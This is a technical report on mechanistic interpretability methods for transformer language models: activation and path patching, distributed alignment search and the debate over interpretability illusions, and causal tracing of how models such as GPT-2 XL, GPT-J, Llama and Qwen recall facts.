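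Wu and colleagues split layer 8 in this way at END, again with trained directions. They measured interchange accuracy, the share of prompts on which the patched model gives the intended new answer. Accuracy was about 11% when they patched the stream entering the layer, 48% for the attention output and 69% for the stream leaving the layer. Patching the MLP's input or output gave 0% in every layer. The attention heads therefore account for most of the change. The MLP result is consistent with Makelov and colleagues' whole-state patch, in which replacing all of the MLP's hidden activity in layer 8 reversed the preference on none of the prompts.

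When Wu and colleagues patched each head in layer 8 individually, accuracy was 0% every time. Yet leaving out head 6 or head 10 from the full set lowered accuracy most, and earlier work had already identified both. Interchange accuracy counts only completed reversals, so a head that supplies a modest share of the signal scores the same as one that supplies nothing.

Patching at a finer grain also requires more runs. Nanda's attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimates are decent for small pieces such as head outputs but poor for whole residual stream states.

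### Patching a direction within a state

Models appear to store many variables as directions that cut across individual neurons. To patch a direction v, a vector of length one, the experimenter replaces only the component of the state along v:

patched state = recipient state + (p_donor − p_recipient) · v

where p is the projection of each state onto v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, adjusting it until the patched model gives the intended answer.

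Makelov and colleagues showed that such a direction can work for the wrong reason. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third value carries the number. The first also equals x, but nothing reads it, so they call it disconnected. The second can affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Patching from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives:

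| What the patch replaces | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch produces exactly the right output without changing h₃. The slanted direction converts half of the difference in h₁ between the runs into a change in h₂ that the network never makes on its own. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The pair h₁ and h₂ neither relays x to the output nor computes it, but a researcher who trusted the score would conclude that the pair carries x to the output.

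They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when they trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at END. The table gives the fractional decrease in the logit difference, followed by the share of prompts on which the preference reversed. For the last column, they removed the part of the MLP direction that later computation cannot read, and the part of the residual stream direction that the heads that copy the answer do not use in their queries.

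| Site | Whole state | Trained direction | Direction without its unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | −8% / 0.0% | 46.7% / 4.2% | 13.5% / 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% / 54.8% | 140.7% / 74.8% | 127.5% / 63.1% |

Patching part of the MLP's state has an effect that patching the whole state does not, and most of that effect depends on activity that no other component uses. The MLP's output hardly varies with the position of the repeated name in normal runs, but varies strongly after the patch. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned. They expect the illusion wherever an unused MLP sits between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They advise searching for directions in the stream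 itself, where no route bypasses the patch, and checking any result by other means. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice, and also chooses its subspaces for their independence from one another rather than for their patching effect.

### The reply and the state of the dispute

Wu and colleagues, who include Atticus Geiger, an author of both papers, reject the word "illusion". Their main technical objection is to the test in the last column above. They apply it to h₃ in the three-value network, which everyone accepts as the right direction, and find that it loses 80% of its effect. By the same calculation, the illusory direction loses only 60%, so the wrong direction would do better on the test in this network.

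The objection succeeds against that test but is weaker against the underlying idea. h₂ is dormant because it never varies across inputs in normal runs, whereas h₃ does. Patching the whole site also separates the two cases, since patching h₁ and h₂ together has no effect.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of preferences, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that the fractional decrease can be large even when the answer stays the same. For example, it is about 50% if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This warning about the metric is fair, but low accuracy is a poor reason to dismiss a single component's contribution, as their own accuracy of 0% for heads 6 and 10 shows. They would regard any stronger cases as evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrying illusion.

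Part of the disagreement is therefore about what a patch is supposed to show. Many interventions create states that the model would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether this is a problem depends on the claim being made. Christopher Potts, another author of the reply, also co-wrote this paper. An unusual state is harmless if later computation ignores the unusual part, and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model normally uses a direction, but not the claim that the direction can control the output.

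In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how often this happens by planting pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. When DAS was trained on the altered models for a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of its successful interventions worked through the planted pathways, as long as those pathways pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on such out-of-range activity, and no whole-state patch did.

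That low figure could be an underestimate, because the test missed nearly all planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The test also flagged some suspicious cases in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions with the strongest signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity.

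Tanyel and Ayvaz compared trained directions with whole-state patches at 18,221 combinations of layer and position in six small models. The direction had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, the direction had a significant positive effect and the whole state did not, but the direction's effect was usually small, with a median of 4% of the total effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the whole-state effect instead of the donor's answer, so it came largely from the training objective. An excess does not by itself make a direction illusory. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also has a larger effect than its whole-state patch (140.7% versus 123.6%).

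Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether effects beyond the whole-state patch should be called illusions. This label makes little difference to how the layer 8 MLP should be interpreted. Wu and colleagues find hardly any information in the MLP's activity about where the repeated name appears. Makelov and colleagues find some, but mostly in the part of the activity that does not affect later layers. Either way, the MLP passes on very little of this information in normal runs, so it neither relays the variable to later layers nor computes it for them, even though patching along a trained direction inside it can change the answer.

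## Facts at the last token of the subject

In the indirect-object task, the right answer is already in the prompt, so a model can succeed by moving a name to the right place. But when GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", the answer is not in the prompt, so some component has to supply it from its weights. Patching gives high scores at the last token of the subject, which here is the end of "Needle". The MLPs at that token may look up the city, or the token may only hold the name "Space Needle" until a later component looks the city up.

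### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 with a method they called causal tracing. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes correctly. To corrupt a prompt, they added Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, and they repeated each run with ten different noise samples. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored clean states and measured how far the probability recovered:

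| What they restored | Where the effect peaked | Average recovery (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the total effect) | – | 18.6 |
| One residual stream state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers, last subject token only | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten adjacent layers, any token | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | 8.0 |

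One state at layer 15 closed 47% of the gap. The best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues chose the best state at the last subject token for each prompt, the average recovery rose to about 11 points. The residual stream also scored high at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as it must in any model.

The last subject token is not always decisive. For "Windows Media Player", the effect was at "Windows", which is enough to identify the manufacturer. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", it was at "Mitsubishi".

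Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs ten layers at a time because restoring a single output had almost no effect. This makes the 6.6 points harder to interpret. A saved MLP output from layer 20 comes from the clean run, so it depends on what earlier layers computed in that run. The score therefore shows that the MLP outputs carry information the model needs for the answer, but not whether the MLPs computed that information or only relayed it from earlier layers.

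### How much depends on the noise

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP patching in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", the peak was barely visible. Across window sizes, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. They suspect that noise disrupts the model here much as it did in the indirect-object task. But they don't dismiss the results from noise as illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

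Part of the gap may reflect what each method removes. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark. Noise destroys that information as well as the subject's identity, so a clean state has more to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the result is very sensitive to the noise level. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer without patching.

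The overall pattern nevertheless appears in other models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models: an early one at the last subject token, mainly due to MLPs, and a late one at the answer position, mainly due to attention. Some of these are masked diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. The early peak was weaker in the masked diffusion models, which suggests that their recall is more spread out.

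### Freezing the MLPs

To find out what the MLPs contribute at the last subject token, Meng and colleagues combined patching with freezing:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
2. Run it again and restore the clean residual stream at that token in one chosen layer.
3. As the run continues, overwrite every later MLP output at that token with the saved corrupted one. The restored state can still act through attention, but not through these MLPs.
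4. Compare the recovery with that of the same patch when the MLPs are free to respond.
5. Repeat for every layer, and then do the whole test again with attention frozen instead of the MLPs.

With the MLPs frozen, restoring states in the lowest layers lost its effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept nearly all of it. Freezing attention produced no such transition. Restoring an early state therefore recovers the answer only if the MLPs after it can process that state. By the higher layers, the state already contains what those MLPs add, so restoring it works without them.

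Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it. These facts accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. In this report's terms, the MLPs would be the computing components and the later states and heads would be relays.

### The same test on the toy network

In the toy network, heads A and C only copy, and the MLP M between them computes V. With the same clean prompt (1, 0) and corrupted prompt (0, 0), freezing M at its corrupted output keeps V at 0 whatever M receives. Freezing C at its corrupted output keeps the copy of V at 0 one step later.

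| State copied from the clean run | Nothing frozen | M frozen | C frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Output of A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stream at position 2, after M | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Stream at position 3, after C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Freezing M separates the states that tied before. The effect of a's embedding falls to 0% because it has to pass through M, while the effect of the state that C has written stays at 100% because that state already contains V.

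The last column shows the limit of the test. C only copies, but freezing it also removes the effect of everything before it. So if freezing a component removes an effect, this proves that the effect passes through the component, but not that the component computes anything.

Freezing is a more informative test for an MLP than for a head. A head may be the only route to another position, so freezing it blocks the effect even if it only relays information. An MLP adds its output to the same stream it reads from, and its input remains available there. If the city were already in the stream in a usable form, later heads could read it, and freezing the MLPs would have little effect. The loss Meng and colleagues observed suggests the MLPs add something the stream lacked. It could be a new variable, a more readable format or a stronger signal, and freezing does not distinguish between them.

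Part of the early states' loss may also come from interference by the frozen outputs. These outputs come from a run on noise, and a patch in an early layer has more of them after it than a patch in a late layer, so the interference accumulates. The test with frozen attention partly controls for this, since early patches also have more frozen attention layers after them. The control is only partial because attention writes less of importance at this token.

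### Repetitions in other models

In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 501 facts. Freezing the MLPs at the last subject token again greatly reduced the effect of early states, and the reduction became smaller after layer 8. Freezing attention barely changed the results. Based on this, they chose layers 3 to 8 to edit when inserting new facts. However, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no relation between a layer's tracing effect and how well edits to that layer worked.

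In GPT-J, unlike in GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs in the very first layers had a strong effect at the last subject token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* attributes this to attention gathering the pieces of a multi-token name, citing as evidence that freezing attention did not weaken the effect of the restored states.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disputes how general the MLP result is. In models based on Qwen, it finds that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at the last subject token. It also argues that freezing does not suppress attention enough, and blocks the output of whole modules instead. This is good evidence that early attention matters in these models, but weaker evidence that attention stores the facts, because a model that cannot combine "Space" and "Needle" will fail to recall the city wherever it stores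 that fact.

### Blocking attention between positions

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer, but not when information leaves the subject. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention from one position to another. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero. They blocked attention in nine adjacent layers at once in the 48-layer GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and tested about 1,200 prompts per model.

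Blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation (for example "is owned by"), lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position thus receives information about the relation first and about the subject later. Information can bypass a block if it moved in an earlier layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked ranges of layers.

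They then examined what the state at the last subject token contains by the time it is read. They applied the model's output matrix to it, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the Roman Republic, the top tokens included "Rome", "Augustus" and "Caesar". Setting the outputs of ten early MLPs to zero cut the share by about 88%, whereas doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. This agrees with the freezing test, without adding noise. It also suggests that the MLPs add many attributes of the subject, only one of which is needed to complete the prompt.

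### Whether late heads retrieve the fact

If the subject's state holds many attributes, some component must select the right one. Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to what each attention layer adds at the last position of the prompt. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2, the top-scoring token from at least one attention layer was the model's final answer. For the MLP layers at the same position, the figure was only 31.3%.

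Geva and colleagues argue that attention does more here than pass on a finished answer. When they decoded the subject's state in the same way, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, but it ranked first in the output of the attention layer. They also looked for the facts in the heads' weights. In 30.2% of the cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose value-output matrix maps a token of the subject to a top-ten list of outputs that includes the answer. In GPT-2, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model.

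The change in rank is weaker evidence than it looks because rank is measured with the output matrix, while a head reads the state through its own matrix. The head's matrix may extract the answer from a direction that barely affects the output matrix's result. Under the working definitions, a head that reads an attribute through a fixed linear map relays that attribute, even if the attribute's rank jumps from 1,000th to first.

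A Google DeepMind team found exactly this arrangement for one kind of fact. They studied 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) Pythia 2.8B predicts correctly, and split the process into three parts:

- Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token. The sport is not yet easy to read there with a linear function.
- The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a state from which a linear function can read the sport. Accuracy is about 90% by layer 6 and levels off around layer 8.
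- A few later heads read the sport and write it at the end of the prompt. The most important is head 20 in layer 16.

To test the last part, they replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name with a linear classifier built from that head's weights. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards at the name also did little harm. By the working definitions, the block of MLPs computes the sport and the head relays it. This is the clearest case in factual recall, but it covers only three sports, and they selected athletes for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability.

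*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied the same model with 106 prompts covering ten relations. It measured what each head adds directly to the logits and split this contribution by the token that the head reads from. Subject heads read mainly from the subject and extract a particular type of attribute, whether or not it is relevant to the prompt. For the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raises the logit of "basketball". Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise the logits of many possible answers, such as various countries, without favouring the correct one. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs at the last position also raise the logits of answers of the right type.

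The right answer ranks first because all these contributions support it. After "The Colosseum is in the country of", the model ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Albania" fits only the relation, and "Rome" fits only the subject. On this account, a subject head retrieves an attribute but does not work out which attribute the prompt asks for. The sum at the last position determines that, so no single component needs to contain the choice. Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism contributes, and they call the boundaries between their types of heads somewhat arbitrary.

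Heads whose own weights map a subject to an attribute are harder to classify. The mapping is linear, so the working definitions make such a head a relay, but its weights contain the link between subject and attribute, so "retrieval" is a fair description of what it does. These heads also seem to rely on earlier MLPs. When Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's state from an early layer, the share of prompts with a successful extraction fell by up to 50%.

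### Locking the subject's state

Freezing tests one type of component at a time. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked when the model can stop processing the subject altogether. For each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), they used 2,000 prompts that the model answers correctly. A typical prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

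The first operation, called lock, copies the subject's state after a chosen layer into every later layer at the same positions. Later layers can then add nothing to the subject, but other tokens can still attend to it. The subject needs no further processing after the earliest chosen layer at which the model still gives the right answer.

Locking shows where the computation takes place, which an ordinary sweep does not. In the toy network, the sweep gave position 2 the same score before and after M. But if an experimenter locks position 2 before M on the prompt (1, 0), M's output never enters the stream, C has no V to copy, and the answer is wrong. Locking it after M preserves the answer.

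Locking first preserved the answer at an average layer of 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, although some facts needed 15 or even 20 layers. In both models, most of the network is therefore unnecessary for processing the subject.

The subject's later states are still essential. Hochman and colleagues let the model process Angela Merkel up to this layer, then replaced her state in all later layers with that of Bill Gates from a matching prompt. The model failed to give the right answer in more than 99% of cases. Other tokens evidently get information from the subject in these later layers, even though the subject's own state needs no further processing there. The later states pass on results that have already been computed, so a patching experiment that scored them highly would be locating stored results rather than ongoing computation.

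Hochman and colleagues make the stronger claim that the attribute is fully available at this point. Locking alone does not establish this. If the toy network moved both bits to position 3 and combined them there, locking position 2 just after A would preserve the answer even though V did not exist yet. Similarly, a locked state might identify Angela Merkel well enough for a later head to retrieve "German". The athlete study supports the stronger claim for sports, since the sport was readable at the name by about layer 6. But Geva and colleagues found heads that hold facts in their weights, which suggests that the claim does not apply to every fact.

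### Minimal computation paths

The second operation, isolate, identifies which early layers are needed. Hochman and colleagues choose a set of layers, called a path. The first layer in the path receives the clean embedding of the subject, and each later one receives the output of the path layer before it. All skipped layers receive the states from the Bill Gates prompt, so any token that attends to the subject there gets information about Gates instead. If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers are unnecessary.

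A greedy search for a path starts from the embedding, jumps as far ahead as it can without losing the right answer, and repeats this from the new layer. In one example, locking works from layer 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 gives the wrong answer, but jumping to layer 4 works, and the next jump leads to layer 8. A path found this way is minimal in that each of its layers is needed, though a shorter path may exist.

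Hochman and colleagues ran the search twice. The primary search had to finish by the layer that locking had identified, but the alternative search could continue to the end of the model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of primary path, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
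| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average layer where the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

Most facts need several layers of processing, so no layer computes the attribute alone. For most facts, the model can also do without its usual layers and use a longer, deeper path. The two paths are partly interchangeable, since for about a third of prompts, each model still answered correctly when Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of the usual path to the end of the longer one.

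This redundancy makes it harder to say where the model computes a fact. A layer can be part of a working path without being necessary, because another path can replace that path. It may then be better to attribute the computation to a set of layers, as with the four MLPs in the earlier example of a variable that forms gradually.

The counterfactual states might have distorted these results, since they supply a rival answer throughout the skipped layers. To check, Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers the latest state from the path instead. Average path lengths hardly changed (from 5.91 to 5.88 for primary paths in Llama), but alternative paths ended deeper, moving from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. The amount of processing therefore looks like a stable property of the task, while the depth at which alternative paths end depends on the method.

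### Transforming a state or passing it on

A layer on a path can transform the subject's state for the next layer, or its attention heads can let other tokens read the state as it enters the layer. Hochman and colleagues separated these contributions by giving a path layer the Bill Gates state as input but restoring its clean output at the subject's positions. Other tokens then read the wrong person's state in that layer, while the next layer still receives the right state. If the answer stays the same, the layer only needs to transform the state.

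In Llama, 50.1% of primary paths and 80.6% of alternative paths had at least one layer that also needed to pass information to other tokens. In Qwen, the shares were 63.8% and 82.4%. Llama's primary paths with such a layer were longer, averaging 7.4 layers compared with 4.4 for its other primary paths.

Some of this transfer happens early. In about 15% of all paths, other tokens had to read the correct subject as early as layer 0, where its state is still only the embedding of the name. Hochman and colleagues had not expected this, since the model can't have computed the attribute yet. A possible explanation is that other positions read the bare name and do part of the computation themselves, which would also fit the retrieval by later heads.

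A second set of tests checked whether the final state of a path is enough without the earlier states. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model failed to produce the right answer.

| What the subject's positions hold | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean path, then the wrong subject in all later layers | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
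| Wrong subject first, then the path's final state in all later layers | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Final state in path layers and all later layers, wrong subject in skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| Final state in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The first row confirms that the later states are necessary for both kinds of path, and the second shows that they are often insufficient. In Llama, the final state of the primary path preserved the answer on its own in only 55.5% of cases. In the rest, other tokens seem to depend on the subject's earlier states too, so the last subject token after the path is not a complete bottleneck. The last row is harder to interpret because the intervention inserts a processed state into layers that normally receive a much less processed one.

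These experiments treat each layer as a unit, so they do not show whether a layer's effect comes from its attention heads or its MLP. The greedy search can also miss paths, and Hochman and colleagues ran it with only two limits on depth, so they regard their figures as a lower bound on redundancy. They also leave open whether the model uses the deeper layers to process the subject in an ordinary run. The alternative paths may be remnants of training that the model uses only when an experimenter forces it to.

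## Tests on single paths between components

The experiments on factual recall froze, blocked or locked many layers at once, so they show that an effect passes through some part of the network, but not which components in that part send information to which others. Path patching tests one connection at a time by changing what one component receives from another and leaving the other connections alone. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the indirect-object circuit.

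### The four forward passes

The experimenter chooses an attention head as the sender. The receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream when testing the sender's direct effect on the output. The test also needs two prompts. Wang and colleagues use an ordinary indirect-object sentence as the original and make the new prompt by putting three unrelated names in the same places, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the new sentence has no right answer.

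1. Run the new prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output from the new prompt in place of its own. Freeze all other heads at their values from pass 2, but let the MLPs respond. Record what the receiver would take in.
4. Run the original prompt a last time and give the receiver the recorded input. Everything else runs as usual, including all components after the receiver.

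The drop in logit difference from pass 2 to pass 4 measures the path's effect. Wang and colleagues average it over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Freezing heads in pass 3 blocks every route through a third head. In pass 4 the sender has its original value again, so the change can only reach the output through the receiver.

The toy network shows how much the test's result depends on pass 3. Head A copies bit a to position 2, where MLP M computes V = a XOR b, and head C copies V to position 3. The original prompt is (1, 0) and the new one is (0, 0).

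| Path | Treatment of M in pass 3 | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| A to M | M is the receiver | 100% |
| M to C | M is the sender | 100% |
| A to C | Frozen | 0% |
| A to C | Recomputed | 100% |

The last two rows show opposite results for the same pair of heads. With M frozen, A has no influence on C, which is correct in the sense that C never reads a. With M recomputed, A seems to feed C directly, and the arrow between these two relays includes the effect of M, the network's only computing component, without showing it. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs, so their circuit diagram has arrows of this kind.

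Path tests can nevertheless distinguish M from C, which gave the same results in every ordinary patching experiment. If the experimenter changes a in one test and b in another, the path from A to M and the path from the embedding of b to M both have an effect, whereas the input from M accounts for everything C does. A component that receives two different variables is only a candidate for a computing component, because it can also pass both on without combining them.

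### Mediation and amplification

Suppose one component affects the output and a second component reads from the first. In mediation, the first component affects the output only through the second. In amplification or calibration, the first component affects the output directly, and the second strengthens or weakens the result. Patching whole components cannot distinguish these cases, because the second component responds to the patch in both.

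An earlier example added a component E to the toy network. E reads C's output and amplifies its effect. The table compares this network with a version in which C affects the logit difference only through E. The logit difference is −2 in the corrupted run and +2 in the clean run. Each row is for a patch that copies clean values into the corrupted run.

| | E mediates | E amplifies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of C | 0 | ±0.5 |
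| Contribution of E | ±2 | ±1.5 |
| Patching C as a whole | 100% | 100% |
| Path from C to the output, E frozen | 0% | 25% |
| Path from C to E | 100% | 75% |

Patching E as a whole would give 100% and 75%. This difference is weak evidence in a trained network, because a third component carrying a quarter of the signal would also produce it. The direct path from C is more informative because it has no effect under mediation.

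The distinction disappears again if E is an MLP and the experimenter recomputes MLPs. The direct path from C then scores 100% in both columns.

A path test can also show that two components with large effects barely interact. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies prompts whose worked examples have misleading labels, which the model then follows. In Pythia-1B, head 5 of layer 10 and head 2 of layer 11 contribute most to the misled answer. Path patching attributes only 1.6% of the effect to the connection from the first head to the second, which suggests that they work in parallel rather than in sequence.

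### A separate copy of the input for each path

The four passes test a path with one sender and one receiver. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalise the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. Their small example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times in this formula, once for each path through the network. Unfolding the network means giving every occurrence its own label:

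G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four inputs are the same, the unfolded network gives the same output as the original, but an experimenter can change the input on one path without changing the others. To test the claim that f₁ does not use what f₀ writes, the experimenter sets x₃ to a counterfactual input and checks whether the output stays the same.

To see how this differs from patching a whole layer, suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples its input, the original input is 1, and the counterfactual input is 0.

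| Where the counterfactual input goes | Output |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12 |
| x₃, the path through f₀ and then f₁ | 6 |
| x₁, the path from f₀ straight to the output | 10 |
| x₃ and x₁, which amounts to patching f₀ as a whole | 4 |

Patching f₀ as a whole causes a drop of 8 points, of which 6 come through f₁ and 2 do not. These two parts sum to the total because both layers are linear.

The number of paths doubles with every layer. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks if each attention layer and each MLP counts as one, which already makes about 16.8 million paths before one separates heads or token positions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore test hypotheses about sets of paths. They declare some paths important, feed a counterfactual input to all the rest, and measure how far the output moves:

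proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the unimportant paths altered) / (average change with all paths altered)

### First results on induction heads

The main test case was induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by predicting [B] after "[A][B] … [A]". In the standard account, this takes two attention heads. A previous-token head records, at the position of [B], that the preceding token was [A]. An induction head in a later layer then attends from the second [A] to that position and copies [B].

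Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the account in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They first assumed that the induction heads take their values and queries directly from the token embeddings, and their keys only from the previous-token head. They then added paths in which any first-layer head reads the relevant token and passes it on.

| Important paths | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
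|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| With the relevant token also arriving through first-layer heads | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

Individually, each link looked moderately good, but together they explained only slightly more than a quarter of what the induction heads do. Most of the first improvement is consistent with a relay. A first-layer head that attends to its own position just applies a fixed linear map to the token there (apart from the rescaling that precedes it), so the induction heads received the same token by a second route.

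The keys hardly improved, because they also depend on tokens further back. Allowing for the last three tokens instead of one raised the total to 55.2%. Examining individual texts where the hypothesis failed revealed that one of the two induction heads also promoted any earlier token that tends to recur, whether or not the sequence before it matched. Including the paths for this behavior brought the final total to 73.5%.

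A high proportion shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that they are the only sufficient set. If many identical components decide the output by majority vote, any set of paths that contains a majority explains 100%.

### Backwards through the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. They first used the logits as the receiver and found the name mover heads, which attend from END to a name and copy it. They then used the inputs of these heads as the receiver, looked for senders, and repeated the procedure on those senders.

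| Receiver | Senders | Where the senders attend |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of the name movers, at END | Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | From END to S2 |
| Values of those four heads, at S2 | Duplicate-token heads | From S2 to S1 |
| Values of those four heads, at S2 | Induction heads | From S2 to the token after S1 |
| Keys of the induction heads, at the token after S1 | Previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 | To the token before, S1 |

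Head 7.3 is head 3 of layer 7, with both counted from 0. The four heads in the first row attend to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. Replacing what they send to the name movers' queries makes the name movers attend more to S1 and less to the indirect object. Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject.

The four heads could do this by sending the subject's name ("ignore John") or the position where it first occurred ("ignore the second name"). Wang and colleagues separated the two with donor sentences like those described earlier. Swapping the names in the opening clause reverses only the position, and using random names in the same pattern makes only the name uninformative. The table gives the logit difference after they replaced the output of all four heads.

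| Name signal | Original place | Reversed place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Indirect object's name instead of the subject's | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and the place matters more. A simple sum fits all six values with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · N

Here P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and N is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Reversing the position alone makes the model prefer the wrong name. The position signal seems to encode the distance between S1 and S2 rather than an absolute position, since taking it from sentences with a longer opening barely changed the logit difference (3.57 instead of 3.56).

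### The origin of the position signal

The S-Inhibition heads send the position of S1 but attend to S2, so they must read that position from what an earlier component wrote at S2. The duplicate-token and induction heads are the obvious source, since where both attend depends on the position of S1.

Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of these upstream heads. When the replacements came from sentences with S1 in a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they replaced the S-Inhibition heads' own output. When the replacements came from sentences with a different name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much.

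Almost all of the position signal therefore exists at S2 before the S-Inhibition heads act, and these heads relay it to END. The upstream heads have so little influence on the name signal that it must come from elsewhere, most likely from the S2 token itself, "John". If so, the S-Inhibition heads relay both signals but get them from different inputs.

This result is also the best evidence against the rival algorithm discussed earlier, in which the model only moves the name "John" to END and detects the repetition there. It suggests that Wu and colleagues, who searched for single directions, missed the position variable in earlier layers, since whole head outputs transfer it easily from those layers.

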